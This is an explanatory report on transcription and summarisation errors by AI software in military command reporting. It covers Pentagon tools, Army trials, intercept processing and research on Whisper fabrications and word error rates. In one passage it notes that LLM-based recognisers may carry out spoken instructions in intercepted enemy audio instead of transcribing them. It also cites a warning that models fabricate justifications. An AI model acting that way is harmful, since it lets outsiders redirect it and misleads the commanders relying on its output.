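# Errors in AI Summaries and Speech Transcripts in Military Command

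## How reports reach a commander, and where software now writes them

A military headquarters is the staff and equipment through which a commander directs a force. Much of the staff's work is handling reports, which they receive by radio, telephone, chat and document, then write down, compare, shorten and pass on. Since the early 2020s, armed forces have begun to give parts of this work to software that transcribes speech or summarizes long texts. Both kinds of software make mistakes, and a mistake made low in the chain of command can reach the commander stated as fact.

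### The reporting chain

A report starts with whoever saw or heard something, which in an army is often a patrol, an observation post or a vehicle crew. They often report by voice over a radio net, a group of stations that share a frequency so that all of them hear every transmission. Each station has a call sign, a short code name that identifies it. At the unit's headquarters, a radio operator listens to the net and writes down the time, sender and gist of each message in a log.

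Many messages follow a fixed format. A spot report describes one thing the sender has just observed, including how many there were, what they were doing, where and when, and what equipment they had. A situation report, or sitrep, goes up at set times and covers the state of a whole unit, including its position, casualties, fuel and ammunition, the enemy's actions and the unit's plans. Intelligence reports travel by a different route. Analysts write them from intercepted communications, photographs, captured documents and interviews, and often grade how much they trust the source.

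Every level then condenses what it receives from below. A battalion's staff combines its companies' reports into one, a brigade's staff does the same with its battalions' reports, and a division's staff with its brigades'. Inside each headquarters, separate sections track intelligence, operations, supply and so on. They brief the commander at fixed hours, and the commander may hear only half a sentence about a bridge that a patrol watched all night.

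### Why staffs condense, and what they lose

Reports to a commander have to be shortened because of their volume. A division might have three brigades, each with four battalions of four companies, for a total of 48 companies. If each company talks for two minutes an hour, the division produces 96 minutes of speech every hour, in addition to any written documents. No one person can listen to all of that, and a commander also needs time to make decisions.

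Better displays do not solve this problem. The US Army wanted one platform to show information from its many separate battlefield systems. After soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division received it, they asked for more control over how much appeared on their screens at once, according to Defense One's *25th ID helping the Army smooth out the wrinkles* (2026).

Human staffs lose information when they condense reports. Suppose a patrol leader reports two trucks halted north of a river crossing, one possibly carrying fuel, with no weapons seen. The radio operator logs "two trucks, one fuel, north of crossing". That evening, the battalion's situation report reads "enemy resupply at the crossing". Each version looks like a fair shortening of the one before, but the operator left out "possibly" and the fact that the patrol saw no weapons, and the battalion then described the trucks as the enemy's.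 A commander who orders artillery fire based on the situation report is acting on a claim the patrol never made.

"Possibly" and "no" are critical words in this example. A critical word is one whose loss or change would alter what a commander does. Other examples are "not", a call sign, and a digit in a grid reference, the figures that give a position on a military map.

Staffs also have ways of catching such losses, though they seldom think of them as safeguards. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Army tests Lockheed's NGC2 data layer prototype* (2026), a speaker presenting an Army trial said that people now listen to radio reports and write down the locations for the map, and sometimes have to ask the sender to repeat a number. The speaker gave this as an example of wasted time. Asking again does take time, but it is also how a tired listener finds out that a digit was wrong. The same listener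 can call the patrol back an hour later, and the battalion can ask whoever wrote the sitrep what "resupply" meant. Any software that takes over the writing should be compared with this flawed arrangement, not with a perfect staff.

### The software and its characteristic errors

Speech recognition software turns recorded or live speech into written text. It is trained on many hours of speech to match sounds to words, and it outputs the words that best fit the audio. When noise covers a word, the software may still output a word.

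A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It writes its output piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text before it. It summarises forty reports in the same way, and unless somebody adds a separate check, no step compares the finished summary with the reports. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned commanders that such models can mislead users by presenting wrong information confidently and by fabricating justifications.

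Two kinds of error matter most for a reader further up the chain. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is content in a transcript or summary that is not in the source. An omission is source content that the reader needed but the transcript or summary left out. In the truck example, "enemy" is a fabrication and the missing "no weapons seen" is an omission, and people made both errors without a computer. Omissions are harder to catch by reading because the text contains no wrong sentence to question.

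The operator is the person who handles and checks machine output before it reaches the commander, whether a radio operator, a watch officer or an analyst. To do this, the operator needs provenance, the record of where a statement came from and what people and programs did to it on the way. If a headquarters files the software's text as its account of what people knew or said, that text becomes a machine-generated record. Later readers may be unable to compare it with the original speech.

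The harm an error does depends on the document it appears in. A wrong line in a draft job description wastes somebody's afternoon, but a wrong digit in a spot report's coordinates can place a platoon or a target on the wrong hillside.

### GenAI.mil: mostly paperwork

The largest tool in service is GenAI.mil, a web portal that gives staff of the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since 2025) access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model followed on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Users can chat with a model, upload files and have it answer from those files through retrieval-augmented generation. The software first finds relevant passages in the files, then gives them to the model to use in writing its answer.

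The department has cleared all three products for Impact Level 5, its highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Users therefore may not enter classified material, such as a secret intelligence report, into GenAI.mil. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) also bars Marines from entering personal and health information.

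That restriction may not last. In May 2026 the Department of War announced its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, under which eight companies are to put their AI products on classified networks. An official told Federal News Network, in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), that GenAI.mil should also move up to classified levels. In late September another official still described that move as a future step. The Army's older tool, CamoGPT, can already process information classified as Secret, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

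The Pentagon describes GenAI.mil as a tool for office work. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave the example of an annual report to Congress. Staff load the papers and the model drafts the report, which he said cuts a 200-hour job to five hours. Michael added that "we're not talking about the warfighters in Central Command", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports that OpenAI expects people to use its model for summarising policy and guidance documents and for contracting papers, among other things. In AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored, a Google manager called the platform's automated assistants generally low-risk and administrative, and said that people review the output.

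Paperwork can also affect operations. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told reporters that they did not want the platform's models used for combat. But in the same round of talks, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested using them for planning at Northern Command and for "reconciling supply and maintenance updates" for logistics staffs. Supply and maintenance are standard parts of a situation report, so if a model misstates how many vehicles are running, the commander has a wrong picture of the force, even if the task seemed clerical to the person who requested it. In its notice, the Marine Corps warns users that output may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete, orders them to verify it before any official use, and holds them accountable for what they produce with it.

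It is hard to establish how many people use GenAI.mil. In June 2026 Michael told an audience that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", and The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users. But the department's Chief Digital and AI Office announced on June 23 that over 1.6 million people had used the platform since it opened (CDAO, 2026). If both figures were right, roughly nine in ten people who had ever used the platform were using it every day.

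Michael was almost certainly giving the running total of users and calling it daily use. Other officials' totals rose from 1.2 million "discrete users" in April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), to 1.3 million in May, 1.6 million in late June and 1.7 million in September. A figure of 1.5 million in June fits that series. The volume of use also supports this reading. In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited 1.3 million users and 77 million prompts, which is about 59 prompts per person in half a year, or one every three days.

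The best available figure for daily use is much lower. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said in September that about half a million people seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The same week, another official put the count at over 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is more people than Mazol said had ever used it, perhaps because his total was out of date or the two officials were counting different things. These counts of logins or people don't measure how often the output is wrong.

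A less prominent tool, the Clinical AI Agent, is closer to the problem of radio reports. The Pentagon has deployed it across its hospitals and clinics worldwide, according to GovCIO Media. It records the conversation between clinician and patient, applies speech recognition, and uses generative AI to draft the clinical note. The military therefore already uses software for the full sequence from speech to transcript to written report, though for medical records. A clinician can check the draft against their memory of the conversation, but division staff reading a machine-written account of a patrol twenty kilometres away have no memory of the events to check it against.

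### Next Generation Command and Control: operational reporting, on trial

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is the US Army's project to replace its separate systems for artillery, supply, airspace and other functions with one shared body of data. Two divisions tried versions of it from September 2025. The company Anduril led the work with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin led it with the 25th in Hawaii.

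At the Hawaiian trial's first exercise, in January 2026, the Army wanted to see whether "an AI pipeline" could automate radio reporting and so get information to commanders faster. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a tool that applies language processing to voice and chat to produce spot reports. A soldier speaks, the software transcribes the words and extracts the report's content, and the location appears on the common operational picture, a map shared by every unit with access. A person did each of these steps in the manual method.

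The speaker who complained about repeated numbers promised that this would end because the number simply "shows up on the map". When the software transcribes the number correctly, this saves time and probably reduces errors, since people also miscopy digits. But if it transcribes "nine" as "five", the symbol appears in the wrong place on everybody's map at once and looks exactly like a correct one. Breaking Defense's account of the trial gives no error rate for the tool.

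Suppliers have since described more uses of voice. In *Island surge*, a sponsored interview in Breaking Defense, Lockheed Martin executive Chandra Marshall said that soldiers had asked to talk to the system without touching the screen, and that the company built them an "AI-driven hand mic" within days. ExecutiveBiz credited another supplier, Raft, with "voice-driven tasking" in a demonstration. Both are suppliers' claims, and no published measurements support them.

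Another part of the same trial replaces the spoken report with a digital one. A photograph published by the Department of War shows a soldier at an observation post in February 2026 using the prototype to send a fire mission, a request for artillery fire, digitally instead of calling it in by radio. Soldiers can still make entry errors on a tablet, but this method avoids speech recognition errors.

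Accounts differ on whether NGC2 counts as fielded. Marshall insisted in the interview that the 25th Division's version is "not a prototype", but the Army called it one until July 29, 2026, when its leaders declared the prototyping phase over and said that deliveries would begin with the headquarters of I Corps later in the year. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division had just used NGC2 in a large desert exercise, described it as "functional but not optimized". According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, reporters at that exercise found that some soldiers had temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

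The July announcement does not mention speech-to-text, so automatic radio reporting may not have been moving from trial to service in late 2026, even though NGC2 as a whole was. Hardware is one reason for caution, because radio reports begin at the front line, where storage and computing power are more limited. Colonel Chris Anderson, an Army data and AI manager, said in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) that AI at the strategic level has almost no limits on either, while "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

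### The Australian Army's radio transcripts

The Australian Army had tried something similar several years earlier. In December 2021, it and Microsoft announced a project to transcribe and analyse speech on combat radio. According to the announcement, carried by MilitaryLeak (2021), the project aimed to give commanders reports and searchable transcripts and to free soldiers for other work. Searchable transcripts are a sensible aim, because a paper log holds only what the radio operator thought worth writing down at the time, and a full transcript would let someone go back for the rest.

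iTnews' *Australian Army runs AI over combat radio comms* describes how the prototype worked. It ran on Microsoft's commercial cloud services. After transcribing a message, the software identified the sender and recipient, extracted what it took to be the meaning, and fed the result to a display where users could search the traffic. The team did all its design and testing with the Army's 3rd Brigade in Queensland. Microsoft acknowledged that the peculiarities of radio speech had required "significant customisation" merely to take in, clean and filter the audio.

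This was a prototype for operational reporting. The Australian brigadier Ian Langford called it an important step towards a "decision support engine", but the iTnews account contains no figures for how many words or call signs the system got right.

### Intercepted Russian radio

Armies also intercept enemy communications. Ukrainian forces increasingly use radio intercepts, and the Russian speech they pick up includes code words such as "carrots" and "tea bags" (Kullab, 2024, *Ukraine decodes Russian 'carrots' and 'tea bags' chatter to save lives*). Even with a perfect transcript, a reader has to know the code to understand such a message.

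Early in the war, the American company Primer showed how software might handle this traffic. Primer's *A New Era of Warfare* (2022) describes how the company took unencrypted Russian transmissions from public radio receivers on the internet. Its software reduced the noise, removed music and speakers of other languages, transcribed the Russian and translated it into English. Other programs then used the English text to summarise conversations, extract names and places, and flag mentions of weapons and anything that looked like an order. Primer says that in an afternoon it found Russian troops reporting heavy fire, losing tanks and receiving orders to retreat.

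This was a supplier's demonstration on real recordings, and the company published no error rates with it, though it did disclose several weaknesses. The summariser had trouble with the way radio operators repeat their own names. The weapons program did not recognise "helis" as helicopters. The program for finding locations had not learned to pick up map coordinates, which artillery units use constantly. Call signs, slang and coordinates are most of what makes military radio different from ordinary talk, and the critical words tend to be among them. Primer's remedy was to have analysts correct the output and retrain the programs on the corrections.

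Each stage in such a sequence works from the output of the one before. If the speech recognition software gets a village's name wrong, the translation will contain the wrong name in good English, and the summary may put it in the first line. Human experts reviewed the transcripts and translations in Primer's test, but the company also said it was an advantage that analysts could use the results without knowing Russian or spending hours listening. An analyst who does not know Russian cannot check the English text against the recording.

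## How speech recognition turns radio traffic into text, and how it fails

Transcription is one stage in a chain like Primer's, and it has several steps of its own. The radio captures the voice and encodes it for transmission. Software then finds the stretches that contain speech, separates the speakers, turns the sound into numbers, picks words that fit the numbers and adds punctuation. Many recent systems do several of these steps in one model, which makes it harder to tell which step caused a mistake.

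### Capture and radio coding

A radio sends only while the speaker holds down the transmit button. People who start talking as they press it lose the first syllable or word, and on a military net that word is usually the call sign of the station they want. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Singapore's air force, lists missing or clipped call signs among the errors that can lead to accidents. If "three two, hold at the bridge" goes out as "two, hold at the bridge", the software can transcribe every remaining word correctly and still produce an order to the wrong station.

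Many digital radios send the rest of the message through a voice coder, which transmits a description of the sound instead of the sound itself. MELP, a coder used in military radio, cuts speech into frames of 22.5 milliseconds and sends six parameters for each, including the pitch and the shape of the spectrum. The receiver builds an artificial voice from these parameters, as *Parameter Enhancement for MELP Speech Codec in Noisy Communication Environment* (2019) describes. Any detail the coder leaves out is lost before speech recognition starts.

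*BUT Opensat 2019 Speech Recognition System* (2020) illustrates what else radio does to sound. To train a recogniser for fire-service walkie-talkies, its developers damaged clean recordings by raising the volume until the signal distorted (also called clipping, but unrelated to the loss of first words), filtering out low frequencies, running the result through several voice coders and dropping up to 6% of the frames.

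Running noise-removal software on the audio first can make recognition worse, according to studies cited by Wee and colleagues. A better speech coder may help more. *RADE* (2025) describes a neural-network coder for long-range radio. When its developers scored it with a speech recogniser, it clearly outperformed ordinary analogue voice radio at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

### Finding the speech and separating the speakers

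A voice activity detector marks which parts of the audio contain speech and passes only those to the recogniser. If its threshold is too strict, it drops faint messages and the log shows nothing for that minute; if it is too loose, static gets through. Both errors can be large. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) tested recognisers on people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The worst transcripts came from whole chunks that the software had wrongly labelled "no speech", and from long fabrications.

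The next step is to label who is speaking. This is fairly easy in air traffic control, because pilots and controllers differ in background noise and sentence structure, according to *Joint vs Sequential Speaker-Role Detection and Automatic Speech Recognition for Air-traffic Control* (2024). *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) uses a single model to transcribe the words and assign the roles, so that it can flag a pilot who repeats an instruction incorrectly. Three platoon leaders who use the same radios and report format offer fewer clues. If the system attributes "moving now" to the wrong leader, the map shows the wrong platoon moving.

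*Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), which used recordings of poets, found that when people talk at the same time, recognisers tend to capture only one of the voices. The transcript then contains one clean message and no sign that there was another.

### From sound to words

Next, the software slices the audio into short overlapping pieces and measures the energy in each frequency band of each piece. These measurements are called features. Newer systems instead use features that a neural network has learned from large amounts of speech. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, compared the two on Chicago police radio and found that learned features cut the word error rate of one type of recogniser from 51.9% to 42.3%. Words that sound alike over a poor channel also have similar features. Radio procedure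 has long had people say "niner" so that "nine" isn't confused with "five".

The decoder then picks each word based on how well it fits the sound and how likely it is to follow the words before it. This step can turn call signs into ordinary words. On the police recordings, the most common errors of one off-the-shelf recogniser were "for" in place of "four" and "to" in place of "two". OpenAI's Whisper tended to write "twenty" for "two" and "thirty" for "three". A reader will probably notice that "to for, move north" is wrong, but "twenty-four, move north" looks correct even if the speaker called station two four.

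Srivastava and colleagues then trained the first of these recognisers further on police recordings. "For" and "to" dropped out of its ten most common errors, but "six" for "two" and "eleven" for "seven" were now among them. The overall error rate roughly halved, though some of the remaining mistakes were harder to spot than the old ones.

The human transcribers marked at least one stretch as unintelligible in about 13% of the police transmissions. The off-the-shelf models had no such label, so they could only write words or leave a gap when they met unintelligible speech. The researchers also built models that had the label, but those often used it in the wrong places, including over a clear "four" or "two".

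Speech recognition systems usually add punctuation and format numbers last. "No vehicles at the bridge" and "No, vehicles at the bridge" contain the same words but mean opposite things. "Twenty five" may be the number 25 or a 20 followed by a 5. Srivastava and colleagues removed all punctuation except apostrophes and spelled out the numbers before scoring, which is common practice, so their error rates don't include these mistakes.

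### Why invented text reads so well

Older recognisers combined a model of speech sounds, a pronunciation dictionary and a simple language model that usually predicted each word from only the previous few. Given static, they tended to produce a few short words in no sensible order. They also favoured likely word sequences, though less strongly than modern systems do, and their mistakes were often easy to recognise. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "orchestra violence", which most readers will correct to "orchestra violins" without hearing the recording.

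Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and a decoder, a language model that writes the transcript using those numbers and the text it has already written. Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that when the sound carries little information, the decoder relies mainly on patterns learned in training. The decoder has no symbol for silence, so it can leave a stretch blank only by outputting its end marker immediately, and its training included few examples of this. If it writes "thank you" instead, "for watching" becomes a likely continuation, and the transcript may contain a grammatical sentence that nobody spoke.

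Some newer recognisers attach a full large language model to the sound encoder, which gives learned expectations even more influence. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists errors that can occur when these expectations override the audio. The recogniser may output the same phrase repeatedly, delete most of what the speaker said, or translate part of a sentence that mixes two languages. It may also carry out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it, which is a particular risk with intercepted radio because the speaker may be an enemy.

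### What the word error rate counts

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with other words (substitutions), D is the number it left out (deletions), I is the number it added (insertions), and N is the number of words spoken.

Suppose an officer says "do not engage vehicles at grid four five one six", which is ten words. A transcript that drops "not" has one deletion, so its WER is only 1/10, or 10%, even though the order now means the opposite. A transcript that writes "vehicle" for "vehicles" and adds "the" before "grid" has one substitution and one insertion, which gives a WER of 20%, but these errors are harmless. The table adds two more cases, and its third column counts errors in six critical words: "not", "engage" and the four digits.

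| Transcript | WER | Critical words lost or changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| do engage vehicles at grid four five one six | 10% | 1 of 6 | Reverses the order |
| do not engage vehicle at the grid four five one six | 20% | 0 of 6 | None |
| do not engage vehicles at grid four nine one six | 10% | 1 of 6 | Protects the wrong place |
| do not engage vehicles at grid four five one six engage at will | 30% | 0 of 6 | Contradicts the order |

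Averaging also hides errors in short transmissions. Wee and colleagues, for example, divide the total errors in a set of recordings by the total words, so a long, chatty transmission counts for far more than a two-word "cease fire". *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) argues that such metrics obscure real harm, and asks whether users can tell a system with a 5% WER from one with 10%.

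Two recognisers can also have the same WER but make different kinds of error. On the police recordings, Whisper large-v3 and one of NVIDIA's recognisers both had a WER of about 51%. Whisper inserted more words that nobody had said (14.0% of the number of words spoken, against 4.4% for NVIDIA's), while NVIDIA's deleted more words that had been said (19.4%, against 11.2% for Whisper). A headquarters that compared only the WERs would miss this difference.

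The formula cannot be used on pure static, because nobody spoke and N is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript of such audio is empty, so researchers count how often a recogniser outputs any text.

### Counting the words that matter

One answer is to score the important words separately. The Naval Surface Warfare Center's *Performance in Noise (PiN)* (2021) is a set of slides about a US Navy project to help sailors communicate in loud places such as engine rooms and flight decks. The team tested six speech-to-text tools and listed a "jargon accuracy rate" beside the word error rate (WER). The slides give no formula, but the name suggests it is the share of Navy terms that the tool transcribed correctly.

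On the separate score for jargon, the commercial product Dragon came first because it could handle abbreviations that people spell out letter by letter. The other five tools tied for second. In heavy noise, a tool called Deep Speech did best. All six struggled with acronyms peculiar to the Navy. The team admitted that it had not fully examined the NATO phonetic alphabet or the phonetic numbers, which sailors use for call signs and positions.

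In *ATCCaps*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Whisper adapted to air traffic control and found that its remaining errors often involved long call signs and place names. They argue for scoring call signs separately from the total.

Such measures still miss some errors. "Not" isn't jargon, so a transcript that drops it can have a perfect jargon score. A list of critical words would include "not", but someone has to write the list in advance, and "possibly" or "north" may matter only in some messages. A score that checks only whether the spoken critical words appear in the transcript also misses added words. The last transcript in the table keeps all six critical words but adds an order to fire. A critical-word measure needs something like the F1 score, which the Navy team also listed and which in its usual form penalises false additions as well as misses.

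Another approach is to have people grade errors by meaning. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* separates errors that obviously change the meaning from those that change it without being noticeable. A reader would recognize "the upper left K9" as a mistake for a canine tooth, but "upper left canine" in place of "upper right canine" looks correct and could lead a dentist to pull the wrong tooth. This grading comes closest to what a commander cares about, but an expert has to review every transcript.

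### Fabricated speech: the 2024 study and what came after

OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, became the best-known case of a speech recognition system fabricating speech. In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran it on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with people with aphasia and a control group. Fabricated text tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers compared two runs and checked the differences by hand. Whisper fabricated phrases or sentences in about 1.4% of the clips. The researchers judged 38% of these fabrications harmful, for instance because they described violence that was never mentioned or named people who did not exist. When one speaker described a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added text about a "terror knife" and a number of people killed.

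This was more likely in clips with more silence or background noise. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, who pause more, and 1.2% for the others. By December 2023, after an update, only 12 of the 187 clips that had produced the error still did.

The researchers also ran those 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller firms, and found no comparable fabrications. They concluded that the problem was, at that time, specific to OpenAI. This was a weak test because they had picked clips on which Whisper failed, and another recogniser might fail on different ones.

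Later work shows that other recognisers also fabricate text. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognisers, three of them from NVIDIA, on recordings of company earnings calls. Human annotators found fabrications from all seven, in 21% to 44% of the clips. The team had selected clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these are not rates to expect in normal use. Two other findings apply better to a headquarters. Fabrications appeared even in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen. The most common fabrications were short, such as "okay", "thank you" and "yes", and on a radio net an invented "yes" after an order looks like an acknowledgement.

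Recognisers built on large language models also produce text from audio that contains no intelligible speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent ones on 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind and speech too faint to make out. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of the clips, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%.

Whisper's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the audio. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran the large-v3 version on 301,317 clips without speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the output, probably because Whisper was trained on video captions. In a smaller test, the rate was 52% for one-second clips, 12% for ten-second clips and 62% for thirty-second clips.

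Zolkepli got a higher figure for the same version on quiet room noise, 61.9%, but from only 42 clips. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate rises to 100%. Zolkepli notes that published rates for the same model on the same audio can differ more than tenfold depending on the counting rule. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a military radio log would contain an invented line, but they show that it is dangerous to feed a recogniser the hiss between transmissions.

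### Attempted fixes

The simplest fix is to use a voice activity detector to remove audio without speech before it reaches the recogniser. In a 2025 study, Barański and colleagues added noises before and after short pieces of speech. Without a detector, about 21% of the transcripts contained loops or known stock phrases. A good detector cut that share to 0.2%, while a weaker one cut it only to 12.5%. The good detector also reduced the WER from 105% to 8%. (WER can exceed 100% when the recogniser adds enough words.)

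The researchers also tried deleting loops and a list of stock phrases afterwards. This necessarily brought the measured rate to zero, because the measure counted exactly those loops and phrases, but the WER was still 17%. Deleting by phrase list can also remove words that someone really said, so the researchers left everyday expressions such as "thank you" off their list. They concluded that none of the methods gives complete protection.

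Other teams changed the model. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version, produced no harmful fabrications on the clips from Koenecke and colleagues, though it looped on ten recordings until its developers filtered out implausibly short words. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer fabrications on non-speech audio with no loss of accuracy. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity while it ran. This lowered the fabrication rate on their non-speech clips from 87% to 27% but slightly reduced accuracy on speech. Xu and colleagues' system estimates how reliable the sound is before transcribing it, and produced text for 4.5% of their noise clips.

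However, a low fabrication rate can be misleading, because a recogniser may fabricate less by transcribing less. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper trained on plenty of non-speech audio. It produced text for only 16.7% of silent clips, but it also recovered just 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original Whisper. It returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated, as soldiers repeat "cease fire" to make sure everyone hears it.

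Zolkepli's own remedy was to train Whisper on noise paired with a blank transcript, and on recordings of a synthetic voice saying the stock phrases, paired with the correct text. The best resulting model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%) and recovered 83% of spoken phrases. On a harder set of real recordings without speech, chosen because Whisper had failed on them, it still wrote words 48% of the time.

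Buyers also need to check how a supplier runs the model. Whisper has built-in settings that discard output when the audio is probably silent or the text is repetitive. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a popular program for running models at scale, doesn't offer those settings. So a headquarters could buy the same model that did well in a test and get more fabrications from it than the testers did.

Software may be able to flag fabrications that can't be prevented, but Whisper's own confidence values are poor at this, which matters for any display that shows them to an operator. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on those values. It reached an F1 score of only 24%, where 100% would mean catching every fabrication with no false alarms. A detector that uses the model's internal activity did much better and caught about two-thirds.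 Of the fabrications, 12% escaped all three kinds of detector they compared, and nearly all of these were single small words such as "was" and "the". The researchers say such words are impossible to pick out without the audio, so a fabricated "not" might also be missed.

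## Transcription error rates in noise and over military radio

Published word error rates for military and radio speech range from 0.16% to more than 100%. Much of this range comes from differences in the audio. The lowest rates come from tests in which people read known phrases in quiet rooms, and the highest from general-purpose recognisers run on real radio traffic. Before relying on any of these rates, a buyer needs to know who was speaking, through what equipment, and which recordings the testers excluded.

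### Tests for the armed forces

The US Army Research Laboratory studies how soldiers work with autonomous machines, partly by analysing what team members say to each other. Transcribing the recordings by hand is slow, so *Using Dragon for Speech-to-Text Transcription in Support of Human-Autonomy Teaming Research* (Krausman, Kelley and colleagues, 2019) tested Dragon on recordings of four people who had worked in pairs to solve a fictional terrorist plot. Dragon got between 91% and 93% of each person's words right. It transcribed the longest recording in about a minute, while a person needed 32 minutes.

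In a second test, one man read 729 words aloud into a headset twice, once without a voice profile and once after a 45-second session in which Dragon built one. The WER was 7.41% (54 errors) without the profile and 5.35% (39 errors) with it. Because there was only one speaker and one reading per condition, some of the difference may be chance.

Both tests were easy by military standards. Each recording had a single speaker, and to be fair to Dragon, the researchers left invented place names such as "Omicronland" out of the first count, although unfamiliar place names are common in military reports. The researchers also judged that the errors left the overall content intact, which is a reasonable standard for studying trust within a team but too low for orders. Dragon sometimes wrote "clear" for "cleared", an error that can turn a radio report that a building has been cleared into an order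 to clear it.

A project funded by the US Army came closer to battlefield conditions. *Complete and Resilient Documentation for Operational Medical Environments Leveraging Mobile Hands-free Technology* (2021) describes a device worn by a medic that transcribes speech around the casualty and fills in the Tactical Combat Casualty Care card, a standard form for recording injuries and treatment before the casualty reaches a hospital. In drills between 2017 and 2019, medics treated people acting as casualties with gunshot wounds, amputations and head injuries, while loudspeakers played gunfire and helicopter noise at up to 89 decibels. The developers counted errors only in the medical speech, which totaled 15,139 words.

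The first version of the software had a WER of 69.9%. The developers retrained it on speech mixed with the noise of guns, helicopters and tanks, which cut the rate to 43.0%. It still got medical and military terms wrong, transcribing "palpable radial pulses" as "pebble radio balls" and "soldier triggered an I.E.D." as "soldier triggered naive do". Adding a specialist vocabulary fixed many of these errors and gave the best version a WER of 33.3%, or one error for every three words.

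The finished cards were better than that figure suggests, partly because the developers had trained the medics to say important things twice, which gave the software a second chance to detect them. Compared with cards that physicians filled in by hand, the automatic cards had 559 correct entries, 137 missing entries and 119 false ones. In a preliminary review, the developers attributed the missing entries mainly to dropped words and the false ones mainly to mistakes with negation.

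This is the most realistic of the military tests, but the speech did not pass through a radio before the software transcribed it. The test also used the older kind of recogniser, and a current one might start from a much lower error rate.

The WER of 0.16% comes from *Automated Radio Operator Utterance Recognition for US Navy Training* (Ulinski, Medjuck and colleagues, 2024), which describes software for teaching shipboard radio operators. A student replies to a simulated message, and the software grades the reply. The Navy required the software to grade 97% of replies correctly as pass or fail. It reached 97.5% on replies that students must give word for word, and 97.9% on replies to which they may add words. The WER of 0.16% is for word-for-word replies that the speakers gave correctly.

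This task is much easier than transcribing a live net, because the software is given the phrase the student is supposed to say and only has to check for it. The 13 speakers recorded in fairly controlled surroundings, and the developers excluded any recordings that were slurred, rushed or too faint. They then adjusted the software using the same collection of recordings for which they reported results.

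The Navy's trainer also had to balance the risk of rejecting correct replies against the risk of accepting wrong ones. At first, the software accepted only 51% of correct word-for-word replies, largely because it wrote "i" when people said "aye". Counting that spelling as correct raised the figure to 90%, and further allowances, such as "turban" for "turbine", raised it to 97.5%. Together, these changes also raised the number of wrong replies it accepted from 9 to 41 out of 1,646, because each extra spelling gives a wrong reply another way to pass.

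### Police, air traffic and launch control

Srivastava and colleagues collected about 62,000 transmissions of unscripted Chicago police radio. On their test set, the best off-the-shelf recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 47.5%. One of NVIDIA's recognisers reached 27.3% after further training on 33 hours of police radio. Its WER was 30% to 31% in two dispatch zones that the researchers had left out of the training, so it had learned more than the voices and street names of particular districts.

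Singapore's air force reported both higher and lower error rates on air traffic control speech. Wee and colleagues tested Whisper on an internal collection of English recordings with Southeast Asian accents. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 93.4%, and the much smaller Whisper Small had 122.6%. Training on 37 hours of these recordings reduced Whisper Small's WER to 9.8%.

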